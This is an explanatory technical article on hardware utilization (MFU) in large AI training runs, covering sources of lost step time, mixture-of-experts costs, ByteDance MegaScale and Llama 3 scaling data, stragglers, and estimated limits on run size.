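The companies with the largest closed models publish little about the hardware efficiency of their training. Even the 21% figure for GPT-3 was calculated by Google, not OpenAI. The best evidence is a 2026 remark in The Information, a technology news outlet. After a leaked memo put the MFU of Elon Musk's xAI at about 11%, a researcher at a rival firm called that rate appallingly low but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

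This is one anonymous researcher's impression, and the article doesn't give the number format or counting convention behind the 40%. But the researcher had no obvious motive to understate how well xAI's competitors were doing, and the remark fits the published figures for large production runs. Among those runs, only PaLM, Llama 3, ERNIE 4.5 and the dense Pangu Ultra clearly passed 40%, along with DeepSeek-V3 if the count includes all of attention.

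## Where does the time go within a training step?

A training step takes longer than its model FLOPs would take at peak speed because matrix multiplications run below that speed, other operations wait for memory, and chips wait for one another.

### One step in milliseconds

Suppose a step takes 1,000 milliseconds, and its model FLOPs would take 400 milliseconds at the hardware's peak speed. The table adds the sources of lost time one by one, using invented but plausible numbers.

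| Part of the step | Time (ms) | Running total (ms) | MFU so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model FLOPs at peak speed | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Extra time because matrix multiplications run below peak | 130 | 530 | 75% |
| Operations that wait for memory | 150 | 680 | 59% |
| Recomputation | 60 | 740 | 54% |
| Exposed communication | 120 | 860 | 47% |
| Pipeline bubble | 90 | 950 | 42% |
| Waiting for the busiest chips | 50 | 1,000 | 40% |

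The percentage points in the last column depend on the order of the rows, so the milliseconds are a better guide to how much a fix would help. For example, removing recomputation from the finished step would save 60 ms and raise MFU by less than three points, to 42.6%, although the last column shows a five-point loss for it.

Real steps don't divide this neatly, because chips often compute and communicate at the same time. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) list similar sources of lost time in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which describes the Allen Institute for AI's training software. They warn against adding up the durations because of this overlap.

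*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a partial breakdown of a 19.9-second training step from DeepSeek's test of V3 on 2,048 GPUs. The pipeline bubble took 2.06 seconds, the optimizer took 0.29, and the forward and backward passes took nearly all the rest, about 17.6 seconds. At the BF16 peak, the model FLOPs would have taken 8.7 seconds, counting attention in full. MFU was thus 44%, and removing the whole bubble would have raised it only to 49%. Most of the loss occurred inside the forward and backward passes, in slow matrix multiplications, memory-bound operations and communication.

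### Arithmetic intensity

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs an operation does for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 but can move only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so an operation that does fewer than about 295 FLOPs per byte is limited by memory bandwidth and can't keep the tensor cores busy.

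Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOPs. If the chip reads each input once and writes each result once, at two bytes per number, it moves 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore:

mkn ÷ (mk + kn + mn)

The next table applies this to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and different numbers of tokens. The first row shows adding two lists of numbers, which moves six bytes per FLOP.

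| Operation | FLOPs per byte | Highest possible share of an H100's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists | 0.17 | 0.06% |
| Multiplying 16 tokens by the matrix | 16 | 5% |
| Multiplying 128 tokens | 120 | 41% |
| Multiplying 1,024 tokens | 683 | 100% |

The chip reads the whole weight matrix no matter how few tokens it processes, so more tokens mean more computation per byte read. For this matrix, memory stops being the limit at about 345 tokens.

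Small matrices also leave parts of the chip idle. Each processor calculates one tile of the result at a time. With tiles of 128 × 256, the result for 128 tokens has only 16 tiles, so at most 16 of an H100's 132 processors have work. Software can use smaller tiles or run several multiplications at once, but smaller tiles reuse each fetched number less often.

Additions, normalization and similar steps have such low intensity that they take far more time than their FLOPs suggest. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured this for one layer of BERT-large, an early language model, on V100 GPUs:

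| Type of operation | Share of FLOPs | Share of runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization, including attention weights | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on single numbers, such as additions | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The GPU did about 320 times as many FLOPs per second during matrix multiplications as during everything else. Doubling the speed of the tensor cores without improving the memory would have cut the layer's runtime by at most 30.5%. MFU would have dropped by more than a quarter, because the peak would have doubled while training became at most 1.44 times as fast.

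The usual remedy is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Separate kernels write their results to memory and read them back between operations, while a fused kernel reads the input once and writes only the final result. By fusing operations and rearranging data in memory, Ivanov and colleagues made the layer 1.30 times as fast as it was in general-purpose frameworks.

Matrix multiplications take a larger share of the time in models wider than BERT-large, which has a width of only 1,024. Their FLOPs per token grow with the square of the width, while the work in most of the simple operations grows only in proportion to it. NVIDIA puts that share at about 70% for Llama 3 405B, which has a width of 16,384.

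### Communication, bubbles and recomputation

Chips can exchange data while they compute, so communication lengthens the step only by the time that doesn't overlap with computation. But overlapped communication can still slow the computation, because it uses some of the chip's processors. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 processors on each H800 for communication during training. When NVIDIA benchmarked the same model with 20 processors reserved, the model's matrix multiplications became roughly 20% less efficient.

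When Reflection trained Beam, a normalization kernel occupied so many processors that communication stalled. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, replacing the kernel shortened the step by 10%, a gain of about two percentage points at Beam's 21% MFU. Tao and colleagues also tried to overlap more communication with computation, but found that this could slow the computation by more time than the overlap saved.

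Some pipeline stages sit idle at the start of a step, while they wait for the first micro-batch, and at the end, when some finish before others. With p stages and n micro-batches, this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, adds a fraction (p − 1) ÷ n to the working time. Eight stages and 32 micro-batches give 7 ÷ 32, or 22%. Engineers can shrink the bubble by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. Four groups per chip would reduce it to 5.5%, but the chips would have to exchange data more often. A larger global batch also helps because it provides more micro-batches.

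In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer cut activation memory by nearly two thirds and peak memory use by about a quarter, but reduced throughput by about a fifth. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, so its low MFU must have other causes.

Uneven work causes waiting even when every chip is equally fast. For example, the last pipeline stage also computes the output projection, so the other stages wait for it if every stage has the same number of layers. Engineers often give the last stage fewer layers for this reason.

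### Larger models use chips better

Korthikanti and colleagues timed models of four sizes on A100s in 2022, and MFU rose with size:

| Parameters | Width | GPUs | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 6,144 | 8 | 41.5% |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 64 | 51.4% |
| 530 billion | 20,480 | 280 | 56.0% |
| 1 trillion | 25,600 | 512 | 56.3% |

In all four tests, tensor parallelism split each layer's matrices across eight GPUs. In the smallest model, this cut a 6,144 × 6,144 matrix into slices 768 wide, compared with 3,200 in the largest. With wider slices, each GPU does more arithmetic per byte it reads from its own memory or receives from the other GPUs.

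The batch and the pipeline changed along with model size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smallest model processed only four sequences per step, so work outside its layers, such as the optimizer update, took an unusually large share of the time. The layers alone ran at about 46% of peak, according to the paper's layer timings. The trillion-parameter model's 64 pipeline stages and 512 micro-batches imply a pipeline bubble, or idle time, equal to 12% of the working time. Without the bubble, its MFU would have been about 63%. With both corrections, the gap between the smallest and largest models is still about 17 percentage points.

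Larger models don't always have a higher MFU, though. In *Mecellem Models*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a median MFU of 20 to 21%, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter model's 18.7%.

### Why mixture-of-experts models do worse

A mixture-of-experts model divides the tokens among many experts, so each expert's multiplication covers fewer of them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives about 128 tokens per expert for DeepSeek-V3, which matches one sequence of 4,096 tokens with each token sent to 8 of 256 experts. By the calculation above, 128 tokens per expert would limit an H100 to about 40% of its peak.

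Expert parallelism can avoid such small matrices by collecting tokens from many GPUs. In NVIDIA's GB200 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, groups of 64 GPUs shared the experts, and each GPU processed one sequence at a time. Each expert should therefore have received about 8,192 tokens, which is plenty. However, expert parallelism adds communication. Each of the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers sends tokens to their experts and then collects the results, which makes 116 exchanges in every forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass.

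Before optimization, these exchanges took about 20% of training time on GB200 systems, where fast links connect all 64 GPUs, and 40 to 60% on H100s, where the groups span eight servers. Better communication software reduced the H100 figure to between 30 and 40%, and overlapping the exchanges with computation left less than 5% exposed. But the multiplications became slower, because this benchmark reserved 20 processors for communication.

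Whether expert parallelism improves throughput depends on the model and the hardware. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that it reduced throughput for a mixture-of-experts model, so the developers left it off. The paper notes that adding experts eventually leaves each one with too few tokens to saturate a kernel.

Experts also receive unequal numbers of tokens. The INTELLECT-3 developers track this with a measure called maximum violation:

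maximum violation = (tokens at the busiest expert − average tokens per expert) ÷ average tokens per expert

If experts receive 1,000 tokens on average and the busiest receives 1,300, the maximum violation is 0.3. With one expert per chip, the busiest chip would take about 30% longer than the average, and the others would sit idle until it finished. Putting several experts on each chip partly evens out the load.

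Some costs grow with the total number of parameters instead of the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, and the chips have to store and update all of them. The Allen Institute's older software also collected each layer's full set of weights from other GPUs for every micro-batch. In a test on eight GPUs by Tao and colleagues, that software became slower as they added experts, even though the arithmetic per token hardly changed. New software that leaves the experts in place and sends the tokens to them kept most of the speed of a dense model. (The test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.)

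Choosing experts and rearranging tokens takes another 9% or so of a layer's time, even after NVIDIA's optimizations. These models also run many small kernels, and the server's CPU may not launch them quickly enough. On GB200s, recording most of the launches once and replaying them made DeepSeek-V3 training 10% faster but used about 7 gigabytes of extra memory.

NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications take less than 50% of the time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with 70% in Llama 3 405B. The benchmarks in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* support this. On GB200s, switching from BF16 to FP8 raised throughput by 22%, from 857 trillion to 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Pedersen and colleagues measured FP8 multiplications to be 1.8 times as fast as BF16 ones. If the same speedup applies here, the multiplications that switched to FP8 had taken about 40% of the BF16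 step. This estimate is rough because the two runs may have differed in other settings.

The BF16 result is an MFU of 34%, so a sparse model can exceed the 21% that Reflection reported for Beam. Tao and colleagues reached 858 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 38% of the BF16 peak, with a 1.2-trillion-parameter sparse model on 512 B300s. They used FP8 for much of the work and a twelfth as many GPUs as Reflection, and both make a high figure easier to reach.

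### What ByteDance changed in MegaScale

The most detailed public account of how to recover lost time is from ByteDance. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, started from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, and added one change at a time:

| Change | MFU | Gain (points) | Where the time came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 47.7% | – | – |
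| Parallel transformer blocks | 52.3% | 4.6 | Attention no longer has to finish before the feed-forward part starts |
| Sliding-window attention | 53.3% | 1.0 | Less attention work |
| Overlap in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 2.2 | Exposed communication inside layers |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 2.5 | Exposed communication between stages |
| Overlap in data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.5 | Exposed exchange of parameters and gradients |
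| Faster kernels | 61.2% | 1.7 | Memory traffic and kernel launches |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 | Idle time, partly at the start of each step |
| Batch three times as large | 65.3% | 3.0 | Pipeline bubbles and other costs per step |

Parallel blocks, sliding-window attention and the larger batch change the model or its training. Parallel blocks give attention and the feed-forward layer the same input and add their outputs, instead of feeding one into the other. The larger batch requires a different optimizer to keep learning stable. Together the three changes account for 8.6 of the 17.6 points, and better engineering of the same computation accounts for the other 9.0.

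The baseline also looks worse because it used a smaller batch. With a batch of 768 sequences, unmodified Megatron-LM reached 53.0% MFU on 256 GPUs. At equal batch size, MegaScale's advantage is therefore 12.3 points, and part of that comes from the two changes to the model.

Jiang and colleagues used a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model to test whether their changes harmed learning. Parallel blocks and sliding-window attention gave a similar loss after more than 100 billion tokens. The new optimizer, with a batch four times as large, matched the old one after about 250 billion tokens. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that a 175-billion-parameter model would learn equally well over a much longer run.

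Sliding-window attention could also have inflated MFU if ByteDance had kept counting the attention work it removed. The paper doesn't explain how it counted FLOPs, but its results suggest that ByteDance adjusted the count. On 3,072 GPUs, MegaScale cut the step time from 29.02 to 23.66 seconds, which made training 1.227 times as fast, but MFU rose from 48.7% to 59.1%, or only 1.214 times. The two ratios would be equal if both systems had used the same FLOP count, so MegaScale's count must be about 1% lower. The comparisons on 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs show almost the same difference. Any inflation would be small anyway, because even full attention makes up only 2.7% of this model's FLOPs with sequences of 2,048 tokens.

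### When a higher MFU is the wrong goal

When developers are still choosing the model, a design with a lower MFU may reach the same quality sooner because it needs fewer FLOPs. Tao and colleagues compare the GPU-hours that a sparse and a dense model need to reach the same quality. On identical chips, with MFU measured against the same peak, their formula becomes:

sparse GPU-hours ÷ dense GPU-hours = (sparse FLOPs ÷ dense FLOPs) × (dense MFU ÷ sparse MFU)

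In a hypothetical example, a sparse model trains faster than a dense one despite its lower MFU because it needs half as many FLOPs. If the dense model trains at 40% MFU, the sparse model needs 20% to finish in the same time. With inefficient software, it reaches about 22% and finishes 1.08 times as fast as the dense model. With better software, it reaches 33% and finishes 1.67 times as fast.

Huawei's two models show the same trade-off in practice. The sparse model has little more than half the dense model's MFU but needs only about 29% as many FLOPs per token. If the chips had the same peak FLOP/s, each chip processed about twice as many tokens per second with the sparse model. Which design is cheaper depends on how much each model learns per token.

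The same can happen with a small change to a dense model. Suppose a new design for the model with the 1,000-millisecond step needs 20% fewer matrix FLOPs and learns just as well. The model FLOPs at peak speed now take 320 ms instead of 400, and the extra time for running below peak falls from 130 ms to 104. If nothing else changes, the step takes 894 ms and MFU drops from 40% to 36%. A team that judged the design by MFU would reject it, even though it makes training 12% faster.

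## Why does utilization fall as clusters grow?

Adding chips to a training run usually lowers its MFU because the work in each step doesn't grow with the cluster. Each chip gets less arithmetic to do, but some of the delays in a step last as long as before. A larger cluster is also more likely to contain a slow chip that makes the others wait.

### Strong and weak scaling

When a training run gets more chips, strong scaling keeps the work per step the same and divides it among more chips. Weak scaling increases the work per step in proportion to the number of chips, so each chip does as much as before. Suppose a team moves a run with a global batch of 4 million tokens from 1,000 chips to 2,000. Under strong scaling, the batch stays the same and each chip's share drops from 4,000 tokens per step to 2,000. Under weak scaling, the batch doubles to 8 million tokens and each chip's share stays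 at 4,000.

Weak scaling keeps the chips busier, but beyond a certain size, larger batches bring diminishing returns because the gradients contain little noise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use an approximation for how much one step improves the model:

improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale is a batch size, and it rises as the model improves. A step with a batch equal to the noise scale makes half the largest possible improvement. Doubling that batch raises this to two thirds, so the step processes twice as many tokens for only a third more progress. Developers therefore usually choose a batch size that suits learning and then add chips to finish sooner, which is strong scaling.

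Several overheads don't shrink when more chips share a batch. The pipeline bubble depends on how long a micro-batch takes to pass through the pipeline, regardless of how many follow it. The exchange of gradients in data parallelism also stays nearly constant. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, with D copies of a model that has N parameters, each copy must receive about 2N × (D − 1) ÷ D numbers per step. Going from 64 copies to 128 raises this by less than 1%, but each copy computes for half as long, so there is less computation to overlap with the exchange.

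### Fixed time in MegaScale's steps

The clearest public measurements of strong scaling come from ByteDance. Jiang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on four cluster sizes, using both NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and their own MegaScale, and kept the batch at 6,144 sequences per step. They consider strong scaling more realistic than weak scaling because the batch can't keep growing with the cluster.

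A simple formula describes most of what happened:

step time = a ÷ number of GPUs + b

A training step's time consists of work that the GPUs share and a fixed time, b, that stays the same however many GPUs there are. With Megatron-LM, a step took 29.02 seconds on 3,072 GPUs and 8.57 seconds on 12,288. The shared work takes a quarter as long on four times as many GPUs, so the 20.45 seconds saved are three quarters of the time it took on the smaller cluster. That time was therefore 27.27 seconds, which leaves 1.75 seconds for b. The same calculation for MegaScale gives a b of 0.57 seconds.

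| GPUs | Megatron-LM, measured | Megatron-LM, formula | MFU | MegaScale, measured | MegaScale, formula | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 29.02 s | 29.02 s | 48.7% | 23.66 s | 23.66 s | 59.1% |
| 6,144 | 14.78 s | 15.39 s | 47.8% | 12.21 s | 12.11 s | 57.3% |
| 8,192 | 12.24 s | 11.98 s | 43.3% | 9.56 s | 9.23 s | 54.9% |
| 12,288 | 8.57 s | 8.57 s | 41.2% | 6.34 s | 6.34 s | 55.2% |

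The first and last rows determine a and b, so the formula has to match them and only the two middle rows test it. Its errors on those rows are 4% and 2% for Megatron-LM and 1% and 3.5% for MegaScale. The formula captures the main effect but not the details. For example, MegaScale's MFU was slightly higher on 12,288 GPUs than on 8,192, which the formula can't produce.

The fixed part grows from 6% of the step on 3,072 GPUs to 20% on 12,288 in the Megatron-LM runs, and from 2% to 9% in the MegaScale runs. Without the fixed part, the formula would give an MFU of about 52% for Megatron-LM and 60% for MegaScale at every cluster size.

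The pipeline bubble explains some of the fixed time. Both systems used eight pipeline stages, with six groups of layers on each GPU, so the bubble lasts 7/6 as long as the work on one micro-batch. If a micro-batch is one sequence, the bubble took about 0.21 seconds with MegaScale and 0.25 with Megatron-LM. That is over a third of MegaScale's fixed time but only a seventh of Megatron-LM's. Most of Megatron-LM's fixed time must have come from other sources, probably communication that MegaScale overlapped with computation.

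The value of b holds only for this set of runs. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on 256 to 1,024 GPUs with 768 sequences per step. The same method fits those runs to within about 1%, but it gives fixed parts of 2.5 seconds for Megatron-LM and 1.2 seconds for MegaScale, both larger than on the bigger clusters. The formula therefore cannot safely be used to predict the MFU of a much larger cluster.

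The larger cluster had a lower MFU but would finish training sooner. With MegaScale, training on 300 billion tokens would take 6.53 days on 3,072 GPUs and 1.75 days on 12,288. Four times as many GPUs would therefore make training 3.7 times as fast and use 7% more GPU time in total. With Megatron-LM, the larger cluster would be 3.4 times as fast and use 18% more GPU time.

The decline can be much steeper if the batch is small. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 32 sequences per step. MFU dropped from 40% on 16 H100s to less than 15% on 256, even though they chose the best way to divide the work for each cluster size. Training on 16 times as many GPUs was therefore at most six times as fast.

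### Llama 3 on 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs

The same effect appeared in Meta's production run of Llama 3 405B. MFU was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, with about 16 million tokens per step on both. Throughput per GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, or from 43.5% to 40.4% of the H100's peak, so the drop was closer to three points than two.

On both clusters, each copy of the model was spread over 128 GPUs, in 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. The smaller cluster had 64 copies and the larger one 128, so each copy's share of the batch fell from 32 sequences to 16. Each micro-batch was one sequence, so each pipeline had only 16 micro-batches to fill it instead of 32.

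With PP pipeline stages, M micro-batches and V groups of layers on each GPU, the bubble adds this fraction to the working time:

bubble ratio = (PP − 1) ÷ (V × M)

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta put one layer in each group. Meta removed one layer each from the first and last stages to make room for the embedding and the output projection, which left 126 layers in 128 places. Spread over 16 stages, that is 8 places per stage, so V should be 8.

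| | 8,192 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 64 | 128 |
| Micro-batches per copy | 32 | 16 |
| Bubble ratio, calculated | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Bubble ratio, reported | 5% | 12% |
| Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | 430 | 400 |

If nothing but the bubble had changed, throughput would have fallen from 430 trillion FLOP/s to about 407 trillion using the calculated ratios (430 × 1.059 ÷ 1.117), or 403 trillion using the reported ones. The bubble therefore explains roughly three quarters or more of the drop to 400 trillion, and rounding in Meta's figures could account for some of the rest.

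Meta had few ways to avoid this. With 2,048 sequences per step on 16,384 GPUs, at least eight GPUs had to share the work on each sequence. Meta divided that work using tensor parallelism within each eight-GPU server, where the links are fast. Using fewer pipeline stages would have meant splitting each layer across more than one server, where the links are slower and GPUs would have waited for the communication to finish. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, halving the number of GPUs that shared each layer made training about 10% faster, but Chu and colleagues show that the batch was too small to allow this on 16,384.

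Doubling the cluster again with the same set-up would have been far worse. Each copy of the model would have had eight sequences for 16 pipeline stages, and a sequence can only be in one stage at a time, so at least half the GPUs would have been idle at any moment. (Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs, Llama 4 Behemoth, differed in too many ways to continue the comparison.)

### Clusters that grow without losing much utilization

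Utilization can stay almost level when the batch grows with the cluster. Jiang and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on up to about 11,200 GPUs, with one sequence per GPU in each step. Megatron-LM's MFU fell by only 1.6% as the cluster grew, and MegaScale's speed increased almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. Utilization also stayed high in Google's TPU v4 benchmarks on as many as 2,048 chips, though the larger clusters trained larger models, which probably helped.

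The two sets of MegaScale runs with the 175-billion-parameter model allow a cleaner comparison, because some of them had the same number of sequences per GPU on clusters of very different size:

| Sequences per GPU | GPUs | Megatron-LM's MFU | MegaScale's MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 46.7% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 6,144 | 47.8% | 57.3% |
| 0.75 | 1,024 | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.75 | 8,192 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

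When the number of GPUs increased eightfold, Megatron-LM's MFU hardly changed and MegaScale's fell by about four points. When the batch stayed at 6,144 sequences, Megatron-LM's MFU fell by 7.5 points with a fourfold increase in GPUs. Nearly all of Megatron-LM's loss therefore came from giving each GPU less work rather than from the size of the cluster. MegaScale lost some MFU to cluster size alone, perhaps because it had already removed most of the other delays.

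Utilization can still fall under weak scaling if the software divides the model in an unsuitable way. Fernandez and colleagues gave every GPU two sequences of 4,096 tokens and increased the number of H100s from 8 to 2,048. They used sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest from other GPUs during the step. Up to 128 GPUs, this collecting could take place entirely during computation. With more GPUs it took too long, because the data travels around a ring of GPUs and the delays add up as the ring gets longer. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, each GPU's throughput fell by 37%.

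Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more electricity.

Most of this loss was avoidable. When Fernandez and colleagues also split each layer over a few GPUs, the rings became shorter and training on 2,048 GPUs became 53% faster. That would bring each GPU back to about 96% of its speed on 128 GPUs. Splitting layers normally reduces efficiency somewhat, so engineers avoid it on small clusters. A set-up that works well on 128 GPUs may therefore need to change for 2,000.

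Better engineering can also outweigh the effect of size. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes an ad recommendation model trained on several thousand GPUs. In 12 months, the company doubled its MFU to 20–25% while the training FLOPs grew fourfold. Differences in models and software between jobs can hide the effect of size completely. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 NVIDIA jobs and found no steady decline in utilization as the number of GPUs increased.

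### Waiting for the slowest chip

A training step ends only when the slowest chip has finished, since every chip needs the combined gradients before it can start the next step. A chip or server that holds up the others is called a straggler.

Even if all the chips are healthy, the slowest chip in a large cluster tends to be slower than the slowest in a small one. Suppose each chip's step time varies at random around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. The slowest of 100 chips typically takes 2.5% longer than the average, the slowest of 10,000 takes 3.9% longer, and the slowest of 100,000 takes 4.4% longer. This kind of variation therefore slows training only a little, and the slowdown grows slowly as clusters get larger.

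Rare faults matter more in larger clusters. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of the machines in their cluster were substantially slower than the others, although tests on single GPUs had shown nothing unusual. If a job gets its eight-GPU machines at random, the chance of including at least one slow machine is 8% with 128 GPUs, 47% with 1,024 and over 99.9% with 12,288. On the large clusters, the same job's MFU varied between runs, depending on which machines it got. After the engineers excluded the slow machines, the peak MFU became consistent.

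A slow machine doesn't always delay the training step by all the extra time it takes. In several experiments, some machines took about 10% longer than others to run the same forward computation, but removing them improved MFU by only about 0.7%.

Software can also turn healthy machines into stragglers. In ByteDance's large runs, MFU gradually declined even though computation didn't slow down. This happened because small interruptions, such as pauses to clear unused memory, occurred at different moments on different GPUs. The GPUs fell further out of sync with every step, and all of them had to wait for the last one before combining their gradients. Removing the code that caused the interruptions largely stopped the decline.

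Uneven data also makes GPUs wait. When Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 131,072 tokens, 16 groups of GPUs shared each sequence. The document mask limited attention to tokens within the same document, so sequences with one long document needed much more attention work than sequences with many short ones. In a test on about 8,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that the busiest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the least busy one. Exchanging data within these groups took 7.6% of the total time, and about two thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest member.

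### ByteDance's study of 3,079 jobs

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much stragglers slow down training. They examined 3,079 language model training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024. Each job used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6% of them (about 110) used 5,000 or more.

The researchers couldn't rerun the jobs without stragglers, so they simulated them:

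1. For about a tenth of each job's steps, a monitoring tool recorded when every forward pass, backward pass and data transfer started and ended.
2. The researchers assumed that operations of the same kind should take equally long. They replaced each computation time with the average for its kind, and each transfer time with the median, because a few extremely slow transfers would have distorted an average.
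3. A simulator replayed the job with these times, starting each operation as soon as the ones it depended on had finished.
4. They divided the original time by the simulated time. A result of 1.1 means that stragglers made the job 10% slower.

To check the simulator, they also replayed each job with its original times and discarded any job whose result was off by 5% or more.

Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU time in the sample. A run at 40% MFU that lost 10.4% of its GPU time to stragglers would have reached almost 45% without them. About 1% of the jobs lost at least 45% of their GPU time.

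Broken machines caused little of this delay. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the slowest 3% of GPUs in each slowed job had run normally, more than half the delay would have disappeared in only 1.7% of those jobs. But those few jobs took three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slowed job.

Uneven division of work was much more common. In 39.3% of the slowed jobs, most of the delay came from the last pipeline stage, which also has to compute the output projection. In one test with nine layers per stage, the last stage's forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's. Moving layers to other stages made training 9.9% faster but didn't balance the work completely, because a layer can't be split between stages.

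Another 21.4% of the slowed jobs showed signs of uneven sequence lengths. A micro-batch of one 32,000-token text needs 32 times as much attention computation as one with the same number of tokens split evenly among 32 texts.

Lin and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger jobs to lose more time, which seems to contradict the argument that more chips mean more waiting. They suggest the effect might not show up because engineers monitor and tune the largest jobs more carefully, and because jobs with long sequences, which suffer most from uneven data, tend to use fewer GPUs. ByteDance also tests its machines for faults and has more network capacity than its jobs need. The results therefore show that a well-run company can keep stragglers from getting worse as jobs grow, but not that size makes no difference. The study also doesn't analyze persistent delays among GPUs that share the same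 layer or sequence, so its results leave out some of the waiting.

### How large could a run get?

The declines described so far depend on particular models, batch sizes and software. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to calculate the size at which even a well-designed run would become inefficient. They built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a model over a given cluster, based on the speed of the chips, their memory and the links between them. In their simulations, the model, its training data and its batch size all grow with training compute, and every run has to finish in three months.

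They define the limit of efficient scaling as the point where MFU drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models on H100s, this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, roughly 500 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3 405B. At 50% MFU, such a run would need about 5 million H100s. In 2024, they expected the largest training runs to reach 10^28 FLOPs in about three years if growth continued at its recent rate.

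| Hardware | Limit for dense models (FLOPs) | Limit for mixture-of-experts models (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, fast links between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and links did. Fernandez and colleagues measured a similar effect when they trained the same model on both chips, using the best division of work for each. MFU was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s.

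Beyond the limit, adding chips still speeds up training for a while. If link capacity is the bottleneck, utilization is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, using eight times as many chips would halve utilization, so training would still be four times as fast.

Eventually, adding chips stops speeding up a run, because some operations have to happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a matrix multiplication, including the communication it requires, takes at least about 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. Their simplified model has 100 layers with two multiplications each, so a forward and backward pass requires at least 400 multiplications in sequence, or 3.6 milliseconds per step. A three-month run therefore has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8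 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters at the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the limit for training a dense model in three months on this hardware is about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs.

These limits are far beyond the clusters on which MegaScale and Llama 3 lost utilization, mainly because the simulated models grow with the cluster. At 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have about 13 trillion parameters, which gives each chip much more work than a 175-billion-parameter model could. The simulator can also use a pipeline schedule without bubbles, and it assumes that chips never fail, run at a constant speed and never need to recompute activations. On real hardware, utilization would probably start to fall at a smaller scale.

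The largest uncertainty is how fast the batch can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size increases with the sixth root of training compute, so a million times more compute allows a batch ten times larger. Researchers at DeepSeek reported something closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch a hundred times larger. Under the cube-root rule, the limit for dense models on H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOPs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, and money would run out long before a training run reached that limit. At the rental prices of September 2024, even 10^30 FLOPs on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

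## How does efficiency over a whole run or fleet differ from efficiency in a step?

Most published MFU figures divide by only the time a run spends executing training steps, so a crash that stops the cluster for three hours doesn't affect them. Run-level MFU divides by the whole elapsed time. It equals step MFU multiplied by goodput, the share of elapsed time that goes into training progress the run keeps. Crashes, restarts and repeated steps all lower goodput.

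Fleet-level utilization is an average over every chip a company owns, including those that sit idle, run small experiments, serve users or do reinforcement learning.

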